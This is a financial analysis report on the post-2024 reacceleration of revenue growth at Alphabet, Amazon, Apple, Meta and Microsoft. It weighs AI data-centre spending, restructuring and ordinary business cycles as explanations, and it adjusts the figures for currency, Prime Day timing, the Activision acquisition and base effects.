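# AI spending, restructuring or ordinary cycles: explaining the faster growth of the large technology companies after 2024

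## The companies, the measures and the three explanations

The large technology companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Together they sell advertising, cloud computing, retail goods, devices and software. Their revenue surged during the Covid-19 pandemic and grew slowly in 2022 and 2023. Growth then recovered, and by 2026 it was fast again. Alphabet's revenue was 25% higher in Q3 2026 (July to September) than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

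The three main possible causes of the faster growth are the companies' spending on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), the job cuts and reorganisations they began in 2022, and an ordinary business cycle that would have turned upwards anyway.

### How the companies earn money

Alphabet, the parent of Google, earns most of its revenue from advertising in Google Search, on YouTube and on partner websites. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025 also lists subscriptions, app sales and Pixel phones as sources of revenue. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software, brought in $58.7 billion of Alphabet's $402.8 billion revenue that year, or 15%, according to figures in Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*.

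Amazon sells goods online, charges other merchants for selling through its site, sells advertising there, and rents out computing through Amazon Web Services. Microsoft sells cloud computing (Azure), office software (Microsoft 365), Windows, search advertising and Xbox games. These lines of business can move in opposite directions. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* shows that total revenue rose 18% in Q3 2025 while sales of devices and Xbox hardware fell.

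Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It does not rent computing power to outsiders (Rajgopal (2026), *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*), so it has to recover the cost of its AI servers mostly through better advertising. Apple sells iPhones and other devices, plus services such as app-store commissions and subscriptions. It has spent far less on AI than the other four, which makes it a useful comparison later in the report.

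Nvidia, which designs many of the chips in AI data centres, is growing faster than any of the five companies. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103%. The totals exclude Nvidia because the five are among its customers. Its Hyperscale sales category, defined as "the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies", supplied $48.7 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue (51%) in the quarter to July 2026. In the October quarter the category supplied $60.1 billion (52%), according to a summary of the company's filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscale also includes other customers, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much the five buy.

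When Microsoft buys an Nvidia chip, the price counts as capital spending for Microsoft and revenue for Nvidia. A revenue total that included both companies would therefore rise with AI spending, whether or not anyone paid Microsoft to use the chip.

### The measures, in one small company

Harbour is an invented company that rents computing to local firms. Its revenue has been $100,000 a year for some time, and it pays $80,000 a year in wages, rent and electricity. That leaves $20,000 of operating profit, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before tax, interest and any gains or losses on investments. **Operating margin** is operating profit as a percentage of revenue, here 20%. **Revenue growth** is the percentage change in revenue from the same period a year earlier, here zero. For simplicity, Harbour pays no tax and has finished writing off its old machines.

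On the last day of year 0 a customer signs a six-year contract to rent one more server for $20,000 a year. Harbour buys the server the next morning for $60,000. Power and upkeep will cost $4,000 a year.

The $60,000 is **capital expenditure (capex)**, spending on long-lived assets. Accountants spread this cost over the years the server should last, and the amount charged against profit each year is **depreciation**. Alphabet generally depreciates servers in equal amounts over six years, according to its *FAQs and General Information*. Harbour does the same, so its depreciation is $10,000 a year. **Free cash flow** is cash from operations minus capex, so the full $60,000 reduces it in year 1. **Backlog** is contracted sales that a company has not yet delivered or counted as revenue. Harbour's starts at $120,000 and shrinks as it delivers.

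| Year | Revenue | Revenue growth | Capex | Depreciation | Operating profit | Operating margin | Free cash flow | Backlog at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20.0% | 20 | 120 |
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 60 | 10 | 26 | 21.7% | −24 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 26 | 21.7% | 36 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 26 | 21.7% | 36 | 60 |
| 4 | 120 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 26 | 21.7% | 36 | 40 |
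| 5 | 120 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 26 | 21.7% | 36 | 20 |
| 6 | 120 | 0% | 0 | 10 | 26 | 21.7% | 36 | 0 |

*Amounts in thousands of dollars.*

Operating profit in year 1 is 120 − 80 − 4 − 10 = 26. Free cash flow adds back depreciation, a non-cash expense, and subtracts the purchase, which gives 26 + 10 − 60 = −24. Over the six years, both total $156,000. They differ only in timing, but that can leave a profitable company with negative free cash flow, as it did Alphabet in Q3 2026. Alphabet earned $40.58 billion of operating profit on $127.58 billion of revenue, a margin of 31.8%, but its capex of $51.4 billion left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion (Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

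Net income, the figure in most headlines, is less useful here. Alphabet's net income fell 24% in that quarter even though its operating profit rose 30%. Xinhua reported that the main reason was an $8.66 billion loss on shares in other companies, after a $10.73 billion gain a year earlier.

Harbour's growth rate is 20% in year 1 and zero after that, though the server earns as much in year 6 as in year 1. To grow 20% again in year 2, Harbour would need another $24,000 of sales, or 1.2 more servers at the same prices, and then 1.44 more in year 3. Capex therefore has to grow 20% a year to keep revenue growing at 20%. Level capex adds the same amount of revenue each year to a growing base, so percentage growth slows. If Harbour scraps the server after year 6, it has to buy a replacement to keep its sales from falling.

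Unlike Harbour's server, which earns money from its first day, a real data centre can require spending for a long time before it opens. Alphabet starts depreciating an asset only when it is ready for use, and spreads the cost of buildings over seven to 40 years. About 60% of Alphabet's planned 2026 capex is for servers and the rest is for data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026), so one year's spending reduces profit on several different schedules.

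Companies also count capex differently. Microsoft's headline figure includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) puts this figure at $45.2 billion for Q3 2026. The summary in AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives $58 billion of cash from operations and $18.6 billion of free cash flow for the quarter, which implies cash payments for capex of only $39.4 billion. Leases and the timing of payments probably explain the difference.

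Depreciation depends on how long a company assumes its equipment will last. If Harbour assumed three years instead of six, its depreciation would double to $20,000 and its year 1 margin would be 13.3% instead of 21.7%, with no change in revenue or cash. According to Rajgopal, the investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2026) carried a similar argument that AI hardware stops being economically useful well before the five or six years assumed in the accounts. But Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the assumed lives reasonable. He instead criticises American accounting rules, which do not require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately and which apply a changed estimate only to future years.

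Amazon and Meta have changed their assumptions about server life in opposite directions. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which Hudson Labs says added $1.96 billion to net income in the first nine months of 2025. A small change in margin may therefore reflect only a change in accounting. These assumptions don't affect revenue, which is one reason to start from it.

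Backlog indicates future revenue, but only for some businesses. Microsoft's rose from $392 billion in Q3 2025 (Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*) to $677 billion a year later, and the company expects to count about 30% of that, roughly $203 billion, as revenue within 12 months. Alphabet excludes cancellable contracts and those with an original term of a year or less. Most advertising and nearly all phones are sold without long contracts, so backlog indicates very little about revenue outside cloud computing. Even there, the expected revenue depends on customers being able to pay.

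### Plateau, recovery and reacceleration

The **plateau** is the period of slow or negative growth in 2022 and 2023. The **recovery** is the return of growth from its low point, from about mid-2023 through 2024. The **reacceleration** is the further rise in growth rates after 2024, above what the recovery had reached. I suspect that much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the recovery and the reacceleration as one upswing. A data centre that opened in 2025, for example, cannot explain the recovery, which began in 2023.

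A rebound can look like a permanent improvement. Suppose a company normally grows 10% a year, so revenue of 110 should rise to 121 and then 133.1. Instead, revenue stays at 110 for a year and then jumps to 133.1. Growth in the rebound year is 21% (133.1 ÷ 110), about double the normal rate, but revenue is the same as it would have been without the slump. The extra growth is a **base effect**, meaning the rate is high because the figure a year earlier was unusually low.

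Nobody can tell a cycle from a permanent rise in growth until after the rebound year. In a cycle, growth then returns to 10% and revenue reaches 146.4. If growth has risen permanently, for example to 15%, revenue reaches 153.1 and keeps moving further above the old path.

Revenue can also jump to a higher level and then grow at its old rate, as Harbour's did. If companies keep adding capacity for several years, repeated jumps will look like a lasting rise in growth until the expansion slows.

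All of this requires an earlier growth path for comparison, and the pandemic years are a poor baseline. In 2020 and 2021, customers bought things they would otherwise have bought later, which economists call **pulled-forward demand**. A trend line through those years is therefore too steep, and revenue can fall below it without being depressed.

### What each explanation claims

The AI-spending explanation is that new data centres and servers produced sales the companies would not otherwise have made. A cloud business rents the capacity to customers, while an advertising business uses it to choose better advertisements or keep people on its services for longer. Alphabet's chief executive made a broad version of this claim in July 2026 (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*), saying that AI investments were "redefining what's possible across every part of our business". A chief executive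 has an interest in saying this, so the growth rates he gave are more useful. Cloud, which sells computing capacity directly, grew by 82%, against 17% for search and 13% for YouTube advertising.

If capacity limits sales, revenue should rise when new capacity opens. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, and Chittum notes that delays in capacity from outside suppliers had held down Microsoft's capex. Margins should fall at first, because the costs arrive before the new capacity is fully used. S&P Global reported that Alphabet had warned in July of modest pressure on its Q3 margin because it was renting expensive outside capacity to cover shortages.

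The main difficulty is that revenue growth can drive AI spending, since a company with fast-growing revenue has more money to build with and more reason to build. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that capex jumped starting in 2023 at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft but not at Apple, and calls its findings descriptive, not causal. In March 2026, S&P Global (2026) wrote that market analysts still could not connect AI investment to appreciable returns, though it thought the cloud providers were already benefiting.

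According to the restructuring explanation, the companies cut jobs, office space and weak projects, then moved the freed people and money into products that sold more. Cuts alone can raise margins without raising revenue. If Harbour had cut its wage bill by $10,000 in year 0, its margin would have risen from 20% to 30% and its revenue would have stayed the same. So if this explanation is right, margins should rise first, perhaps after a dip while the company pays severance, and revenue should follow in the businesses that received the resources.

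Alphabet took charges for job cuts and office space in 2023 and 2024. Its operating margin was 27.4% in 2023 ($84.3 billion ÷ $307.4 billion), 32.1% in 2024 ($112.4 billion ÷ $350.0 billion) and 32.0% in 2025 ($129.0 billion ÷ $402.8 billion). These margins are consistent with both restructuring and an ordinary cycle, because margins also rise when sales recover and costs stay the same.

The cyclical explanation is that demand recovered for reasons outside the companies' control, as customers became ready to buy again after their pandemic purchases and advertisers and businesses increased their budgets. If so, companies that spent little on AI should also have rebounded, as should businesses such as online retail, where AI capacity matters less. Apple is the obvious company to check, but it is an imperfect test because its sales follow their own cycle, driven by new iPhone models and the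 age of people's existing phones.

| | AI spending | Restructuring | Ordinary cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Growth rises after new capacity opens, which may be long after the capex | Margins rise first and revenue later | Growth rebounds when demand does, whatever the dates of capex or job cuts |
| Where growth appears | Mostly where companies sell or use the capacity: cloud, then advertising | Businesses that received the freed people and money | Broadly, including at Apple, in retail and at companies that spent little on AI |
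| Margins | Early pressure from depreciation, energy and rented capacity; gains if the capacity fills | An early rise, before revenue responds | A rise alongside sales, because many costs are fixed |
| Persistence | Lasts while capacity and paying demand keep growing | Margin gain may last; the lift to growth fades once the shift is complete | Fades once revenue is back on its earlier path |
| Evidence that would count against it | Equal growth in businesses with little new AI capacity | Revenue growth that comes before any gain in margins | Growth that keeps rising after revenue has regained its earlier path |

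These explanations can all be true at once, and they reinforce each other. Savings from job cuts and a recovery in advertising both help to pay for servers. Some events also fit two of the explanations. For example, Amazon cut about 16,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026 and Meta cut more than 2,000, and Yu and colleagues note that nearly all the companies making large cuts in those months gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason.

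Dividing growth among causes is harder than dividing it among businesses. A business's **growth contribution**, the part of a company's revenue increase that came from that business, can be found by subtraction, but the effects of causes can depend on each other. Suppose local demand picks up in the year Harbour buys its server. Without the server, Harbour could have made $5,000 of extra sales with its old machines. With the server but no pickup in demand, it would have found no new customers. With both, revenue rises by $25,000. The server gets credit for $20,000 if demand is counted first, and for nothing if the server is counted first. Its share is therefore somewhere between zero and $20,000. Harbour's own accounts are not enough to narrow that range, but a comparison with a similar company that had the same demand and bought no server could.

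## Revenue growth from 2019 to 2026, made comparable

The five companies had combined revenue of $2.06 trillion in 2025, more than twice the $915 billion they had in 2019. Growth peaked at 28% in 2021, fell to 7% in 2022 and then rose every year, reaching 14% in 2025.

| Year | Alphabet | Amazon | Apple | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 161.9 (+18) | 280.5 (+20) | 267.7 (+2) | 70.7 (+27) | 134.2 (+13) | 915.0 (+13.6) |
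| 2020 | 182.5 (+13) | 386.1 (+38) | 294.1 (+10) | 86.0 (+22) | 153.3 (+14) | 1,102.0 (+20.4) |
| 2021 | 257.6 (+41) | 469.8 (+22) | 378.3 (+29) | 117.9 (+37) | 184.9 (+21) | 1,408.6 (+27.8) |
| 2022 | 282.8 (+10) | 514.0 (+9) | 387.5 (+2) | 116.6 (−1) | 204.1 (+10) | 1,505.1 (+6.8) |
| 2023 | 307.4 (+9) | 574.8 (+12) | 385.7 (0) | 134.9 (+16) | 227.6 (+12) | 1,630.4 (+8.3) |
| 2024 | 350.0 (+14) | 638.0 (+11) | 395.8 (+3) | 164.5 (+22) | 261.8 (+15) | 1,810.0 (+11.0) |
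| 2025 | 402.8 (+15) | 716.9 (+12) | 435.6 (+10) | 201.0 (+22) | 305.5 (+17) | 2,061.8 (+13.9) |

*Billions of dollars in calendar years, with percentage growth in brackets. Provisional, pending a check against company filings: all figures for Apple and Microsoft, those for Amazon and Meta before 2024, Alphabet's for 2019 and 2020, and therefore the totals.*

The most reliable figures are Alphabet's for 2021 and for 2023 to 2025, from edgar.tools, and the 2024 and 2025 figures that Amazon and Meta (2026) published in their year-end results.

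Calendar years matter here because Apple's financial year ends in late September and Microsoft's at the end of June. Adding up the companies' revenue by financial year gives total growth of 29% in 2021, 9% in 2022, 7% in 2023, 11% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. That puts the low point in 2023, a year too late, because Microsoft's 2022 financial year began in July 2021, when sales were still booming, and the weak last quarter of calendar 2022 fell into both companies' 2023 financial years.

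Two facts in the table are evidence against the usual view that growth has accelerated steadily in the AI era. Growth in 2025 was about the same as in 2019, before the pandemic. And more than half of the increase in growth between 2024 and 2025 came from Apple, which has spent far less on AI than the others. Without Apple, growth rose only from 13.6% in 2024 (1,414.3 ÷ 1,244.7) to 15.0% in 2025 (1,626.2 ÷ 1,414.3).

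### Dating the low point and the recovery

Annual figures are too coarse to date a turning point, so the next table gives each quarter's revenue growth over the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Alphabet | Amazon | Apple | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2021 | 34 | 44 | 54 | 48 | 19 | 41 |
| Q2 2021 | 62 | 27 | 36 | 56 | 21 | 36 |
| Q3 2021 | 41 | 15 | 29 | 35 | 22 | 26 |
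| Q4 2021 | 32 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Q1 2022 | 23 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| Q2 2022 | 13 | 7 | 2 | −1 | 12 | 7 |
| Q3 2022 | 6 | 15 | 8 | −4 | 11 | 9 |
| Q4 2022 | 1 | 9 | −5 | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| Q1 2023 | 3 | 9 | −3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Q2 2023 | 7 | 11 | −1 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Q3 2023 | 11 | 13 | −1 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| Q4 2023 | 13 | 14 | 2 | 25 | 18 | 12 |
| Q1 2024 | 15 | 13 | −4 | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Q2 2024 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
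| Q3 2024 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| Q4 2024 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| Q1 2025 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Q2 2025 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| Q3 2025 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 18 | 15 |
| Q4 2025 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Q1 2026 | 22 | 17 | 16.5* | 30* | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | 24 | 20 | 16.5* | 30* | – | – |
| Q3 2026 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 26 | 19 | 17 |

*Per cent. An asterisk marks growth over the two quarters combined; a dash marks a missing figure. Rates before Q3 2025 are provisional unless the text names a source for them, as are Apple's from Q3 2025 to Q2 2026, Microsoft's for Q4 2025 and the totals.*

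Total growth was lowest in Q4 2022, at about 1%. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft had their weakest quarter then. Meta's revenue fell by about 4% in both Q3 and Q4. Amazon slowed earlier, growing only 7% in the first two quarters of 2022.

The recovery began in 2023. Amazon and Meta were growing by more than 10% again in the second quarter of that year, and Alphabet and Microsoft in the third. AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* describes Q3 2026 as Alphabet's thirteenth double-digit quarter in a row, which means the run began in Q3 2023. Apple's revenue, by contrast, was still shrinking in Q1 2024 and did not grow by 10% until Q2 2025.

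Alphabet's revenue rose 25% in Q3 2026, from $102.3 billion to $127.6 billion (凤凰网, *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报*, 2026). Meta's revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion (Meta, 2026), and Microsoft's rose 19% to $92.3 billion (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*). Apple and Amazon each grew 12%, to $114.5 billion (Apple, 2026) and $201.9 billion (Amazon, 2026). The five companies' combined revenue was $600.9 billion, up 16.9% from about $513.9 billion a year earlier.

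Meta's revenue grew faster earlier in the year. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports revenue of $181,712 million for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting Q3 leaves $117,111 million for the first half. Subtracting Q3 and Q4 from full-year 2025 revenue leaves $89,831 million (200,966 − 51,242 − 59,893), so first-half growth was 30%. Apple's growth also slowed. Its revenue for the year to September 2026 was $479 billion, which implies growth of about 16.5% in the first half of calendar 2026.

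The fair test of reacceleration compares each company's revenue growth with its best quarter between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Growth in those quarters was 15% for Alphabet, 6% for Apple, 18% for Microsoft, 27% for Meta and 14% for Amazon. On headline figures, Alphabet and Apple had clearly reaccelerated by Q3 2026. Microsoft exceeded its earlier best by only one percentage point, while Meta and Amazon were growing more slowly than at theirs. The corrections below change the results for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

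### Exchange rates

All five companies report in dollars but sell worldwide. If the euro falls from $1.20 to $1.05, a €100 subscription brings in $105 instead of $120. Dollar revenue falls by 12.5% although the customer still pays €100. Constant-currency growth removes this effect by converting this year's foreign sales at last year's exchange rates.

The dollar rose sharply in 2022 and made the plateau look deeper than it was. Alphabet's figures allow the cleanest comparison with recent quarters.

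| Quarter | Reported growth | Constant-currency growth | Currency effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 6% | 11% | −5 points |
| Q4 2022 | 1% | 7% | −6 points |
| Q1 2025 | 12% | 14% | −2 points |
| Q3 2025 | 16% | 15% | +1 point |
| Q4 2025 | 18% | 17% | +1 point |
| Q1 2026 | 22% | 19% | +3 points |
| Q2 2026 | 24% | 23% | +1 point |
| Q3 2026 | 25% | 25% | 0 |

Alphabet's 2022 figures are from RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Results Miss Street View As YouTube Ad Revenues Drop* and the company's year-end release. Over the full year, its revenue grew 10% as reported and 14% in constant currency. If the other four companies also lost about four points, total growth in 2022 was closer to 11%, the reported rate for 2024, than to 7%. This estimate is rough because each company has its own mix of currencies, but it suggests that a strong dollar caused much of the plateau in the reported total.

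Currency also accounted for some of the recovery. Alphabet's reported growth rose ten percentage points between Q4 2022 and Q3 2023, from 1% to 11%. If exchange rates had little effect on the later quarter, constant-currency growth rose only four points, from 7% to 11%, and the other six points came from the end of the currency drag.

Currency matters much less for the reacceleration. It reduced Alphabet's reported growth in Q1 2025 but was adding slightly to it by Q3 (Alphabet, 2025). It accounted for one point of the 18% growth reported for Q4 and three points in Q1 2026, the largest gain in the table, before the gain shrank again in Q2 (Alphabet, 2026). From Q1 2025 to Q3 2026, reported growth rose 13 points and constant-currency growth rose 11, so most of Alphabet's acceleration remains after the currency correction.

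Currency changes added no more than about two percentage points to the other companies' recent growth. A weaker dollar added $2.9 billion to Amazon's sales in Q1 2026, raising growth from 15% to 17% (Amazon, 2026). Meta's growth in Q4 2025 was 24% as reported and 23% in constant currency, according to its securities filing, and both figures were 22% for the full year. Microsoft's Q3 2026 release gives constant-currency rates only for the lines where they differ from the reported rates. It gives none for total revenue, so currency probably made no difference to the rounded 19% growth.

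The boost to growth from a weaker dollar has ended. By Q3 2026 currency was slightly reducing Amazon's growth, and 杨 reports that Meta expects it to take about one percentage point off growth in Q4.

### Calendar shifts

Amazon's growth fell from 20% in Q2 2026 to 12% in Q3, mainly because Prime Day, its annual sale for subscribers, moved to an earlier quarter in most large countries. In 2025 the whole event fell in July, in the third quarter. In 2026 Amazon held it in June in those countries, so the sales counted towards the second quarter.

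| Measure of Q3 2026 growth | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 201.9 ÷ 180.2 | 12.0% |
| In constant currency | (201.9 + 0.9) ÷ 180.2 | 12.5%, which Amazon rounds to 13% |
| In constant currency, without the Prime Day shift | 12.5% + about 4 points | about 16.5% |

*Revenue in billions of dollars.*

Both adjustments come from Amazon, which put the currency loss at $0.9 billion and said growth would have been "approximately 400 basis points" (four percentage points) higher without the Prime Day shift. Amazon (2026) had given nearly the same estimate of the Prime Day effect in July, three months before the results, when it forecast Q3 growth of 9% to 12%. That makes the adjustment less suspect, although it flatters the company. Four points imply that about $6.2 billion of sales moved out of the quarter, because 201.9 ÷ (180.2 − 6.2) gives growth of 16%.

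Adding the second and third quarters together also removes the Prime Day problem, without relying on an estimate from Amazon, because the event fell in one of those two quarters in both years. Their combined revenue rose 15.7%, from $347.9 billion (167.7 + 180.2) in 2025 to $402.5 billion (200.6 + 201.9) in 2026, compared with growth of 13.4% in 2025. Amazon was therefore growing faster than a year before, but neither the second quarter's 20% nor the third quarter's 12% reflects its underlying growth well. EMARKETER's *Amazon builds a stronger retail ecosystem with AI, ads, and grocery* (2026) also noted, when the second-quarter results came out, that Prime Day's timing had flattered them.

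In 2022, Prime Day moved back from June to July, which explains part of the jump in Amazon's growth from 7% in Q2 to 15% in Q3. The calendar also distorts Apple's growth, because the company reports in whole weeks. Its quarter to December 2022 had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so its 2% growth a year later, which compares 13 weeks with 14, understates how well it was selling.

Totals for twelve months at a time remove most of these distortions. Years ending in September also match Apple's own financial year.

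| Growth in the year to September | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 5.3% | 14.4% | 13.4% | 22.2% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 11.9% | 11.5% | 15.3% |
| Apple | −2.8% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 15.1% |
| Meta | 7.5% | 23.1% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Microsoft | 7.5% | 16.4% | 15.6% | – |

*Calculated from quarterly revenue, much of it provisional before Q3 2025.*

On this measure, every company except Apple grew slightly more slowly in the year to September 2025 than in the year before. The reacceleration is therefore more recent than "after 2024" suggests. For Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, nearly all of it falls in the four quarters starting in October 2025. Any explanation has to account for why growth picked up then, more than two years after the recovery began.

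### Acquisitions

When one company buys another, it adds the other's sales to its own, so its growth rate jumps for four quarters even if neither business sells more. The largest case here is Microsoft's purchase of the games publisher Activision Blizzard, which closed in October 2023.

Microsoft's revenue in Q4 2023 was $62.0 billion, up 18% from $52.7 billion a year earlier. Activision, which Microsoft acquired that quarter, contributed roughly $2.1 billion, a provisional figure. Without Activision, revenue would have grown about 14% (59.9 ÷ 52.7), compared with 13% in the quarter before the deal. The acquisition therefore accounts for most of the apparent acceleration.

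Activision's sales raised Microsoft's growth rate until Q3 2024. If those sales stayed at around $2 billion a quarter, Microsoft's growth without them was about 12% to 14% during the recovery, rather than the reported 15% to 18%. From the next quarter onwards, the year-earlier figures also include Activision, so adding it no longer raises the growth rate. This explains part of the fall from 16% to 12% in Q4 2024. The 19% growth in Q3 2026 needs no such correction, so it is about five points above the top of the corrected recovery range, rather than one point above the reported range.

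### Base effects and the choice of starting year

Meta's rebound is the clearest base effect among the five. Its revenue was $117.9 billion in 2021, $116.6 billion in 2022 and $134.9 billion in 2023. The 16% growth in 2023 therefore followed a 1% fall. Over the two years together, revenue rose by 14.4% (134.9 ÷ 117.9). The **compound growth** rate, which is the steady annual rate that produces the same result, is the square root of 1.144, minus one, or 7.0%.

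The same method shows that Meta's growth had reaccelerated by Q3 2026. Headline growth was 27% in Q1 2024, the best quarter of its recovery, but the comparison was with a weak quarter a year earlier. Revenue was only 31% above Q1 2022, a compound rate of 14% a year. The 26% growth in Q3 2026 was measured against a strong quarter. Earnings Whispers' *Meta Platforms Beats* (2025) gives growth of 26.2% for Q3 2025, so the compound rate over the two years to Q3 2026 was about 26% a year.

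Compound growth has a weakness of its own, which is that somebody has to pick the starting year.

| Annual compound growth to 2025 | From 2019 | From 2021 | From 2022 | Growth in 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 16.4% | 11.8% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Amazon | 16.9% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Apple | 8.5% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Meta | 19.0% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 22.2% |
| Microsoft | 14.7% | 13.4% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
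| Total | 14.5% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 13.9% |

*Calculated from the annual revenue table, and provisional where its figures are. The total from 2019, for example, is (2,061.8 ÷ 915.0) to the power of one-sixth, minus one.*

Whether growth in 2025 looks unusual depends on the starting year. The 2025 rate of 13.9% is well above the average of 10.0% measured from 2021, but slightly below the average measured from 2019. The average from 2021 is lower because it starts at the height of the pandemic boom. Both calculations are correct, but the 2019 start is the better check on the whole period because it includes both the surge and the slowdown that followed, though it still counts Activision's revenue as growth. Leaving out an assumed $8 billion of Activision revenue in 2025 lowers Microsoft's rate from 14.7% to about 14.2%.

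Alphabet's revenue is now growing 25% a year, well above its compound average of 14.4% a year over the five years to Q3 2026. That average starts from revenue of $65.1 billion in Q3 2021 (Webster, 2021, *Google Earnings*). Starting from the weaker third quarter of 2022 raises the average only to 16.6%, so no reasonable choice of starting year accounts for the 25%.

After all the corrections, each of the five companies was growing faster in Q3 2026 than during its recovery. Meta's growth rate rose the most, by about 12 points (26%, against a compound 14% in its best recovery quarter), followed by Alphabet's, which rose by about ten. Amazon's probably rose the least, from 14% in its best recovery quarter to about 16% in Q3 2026, adjusted for Prime Day. The same adjustment raises the five companies' combined Q3 growth from 16.9% to about 18% (600.9 ÷ 507.7).

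Extending the five companies' 2019 growth rate of 13.6% a year gives a baseline that avoids the pandemic years. Their combined revenue was 19% above that path in 2021, 12% in 2022, 7% in 2023 and about 5% in both 2024 and 2025. The companies therefore lost part of the pandemic's extra sales, but their revenue stayed above the path even in the plateau. By Q3 2026 the gap had widened to 9% ($600.9 billion, against $549 billion if revenue had grown 13.6% a year since Q3 2019). One year is a weak basis for a trend, however, and 2019 was a poor year for Apple. If the path rose 15% a year instead, revenue in Q3 2026 would be almost exactly on it.

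## Which lines of business supplied the growth

Cloud computing supplied 45% of the five companies' combined revenue increase in Q3 2026, although it had made up only 14% of their revenue a year earlier. The combined revenue of the three big cloud businesses, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, grew 56%. Revenue from everything else the companies sell grew 11%, about the same rate as two years before.

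Two simple formulas produce these results:

Contribution, in percentage points = increase in the line's revenue ÷ the company's total revenue a year earlier × 100

Share of growth = increase in the line's revenue ÷ increase in the company's total revenue × 100

Google Cloud supplied 62% of Alphabet's revenue growth. Its revenue rose by $15.552 billion, from $15.157 billion to $30.709 billion, according to 凤凰网. Alphabet's total revenue rose by $25.231 billion, from $102.346 billion a year earlier. Google Cloud therefore contributed 15.2 percentage points (15.552 ÷ 102.346) of the company's 24.7% growth.

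The contributions of a company's lines of business add up to its growth rate. If one line shrinks, its contribution is negative, and the other lines' shares of the growth add up to more than 100%.

A line's contribution to company growth also equals its share of the previous year's revenue multiplied by its own growth rate. Google Cloud made up 14.8% of Alphabet's revenue the year before and grew 102.6%, which again gives 15.2 percentage points. A small line therefore has to grow very fast to add much to the company's growth.

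### Each company in Q3 2026

| Company and line | Increase ($ billion) | Line's own growth | Contribution (points) | Share of company's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet** | 25.2 | 25% | 24.7 | 100% |
| Google Cloud | 15.6 | 103% | 15.2 | 62% |
| Advertising | 7.8 | 11% | 7.7 | 31% |
| Everything else | 1.8 | 14% | 1.8 | 7% |
| **Amazon** | 21.7 | 12% | 12.0 | 100% |
| AWS | 13.0 | 39% | 7.2 | 60% |
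| Everything else | 8.7 | 6% | 4.8 | 40% |
| **Apple** | 12.0 | 12% | 11.7 | 100% |
| iPhone | 8.6 | 18% | 8.4 | 72% |
| Services | 2.8 | 10% | 2.7 | 23% |
| Mac | 2.1 | 24% | 2.0 | 17% |
| iPad and wearables | −1.4 | −9% | −1.4 | −12% |
| **Meta** (nearly all advertising) | 13.4 | 26% | 26.1 | 100% |
| **Microsoft** | 14.6 | 19% | 18.8 | 100% |
| Azure | 10.8 | 48% | 13.9 | 74% |
| Everything else | 3.8 | 7% | 5.0 | 26% |

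*Lines may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Some of the year-earlier figures come from dividing current revenue by one plus its growth rate. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports Azure revenue of $33.17 billion, up 48%, which implies about $22.4 billion a year earlier (33.17 ÷ 1.48). Amazon reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, up 39.3%, which implies $33.0 billion a year earlier.

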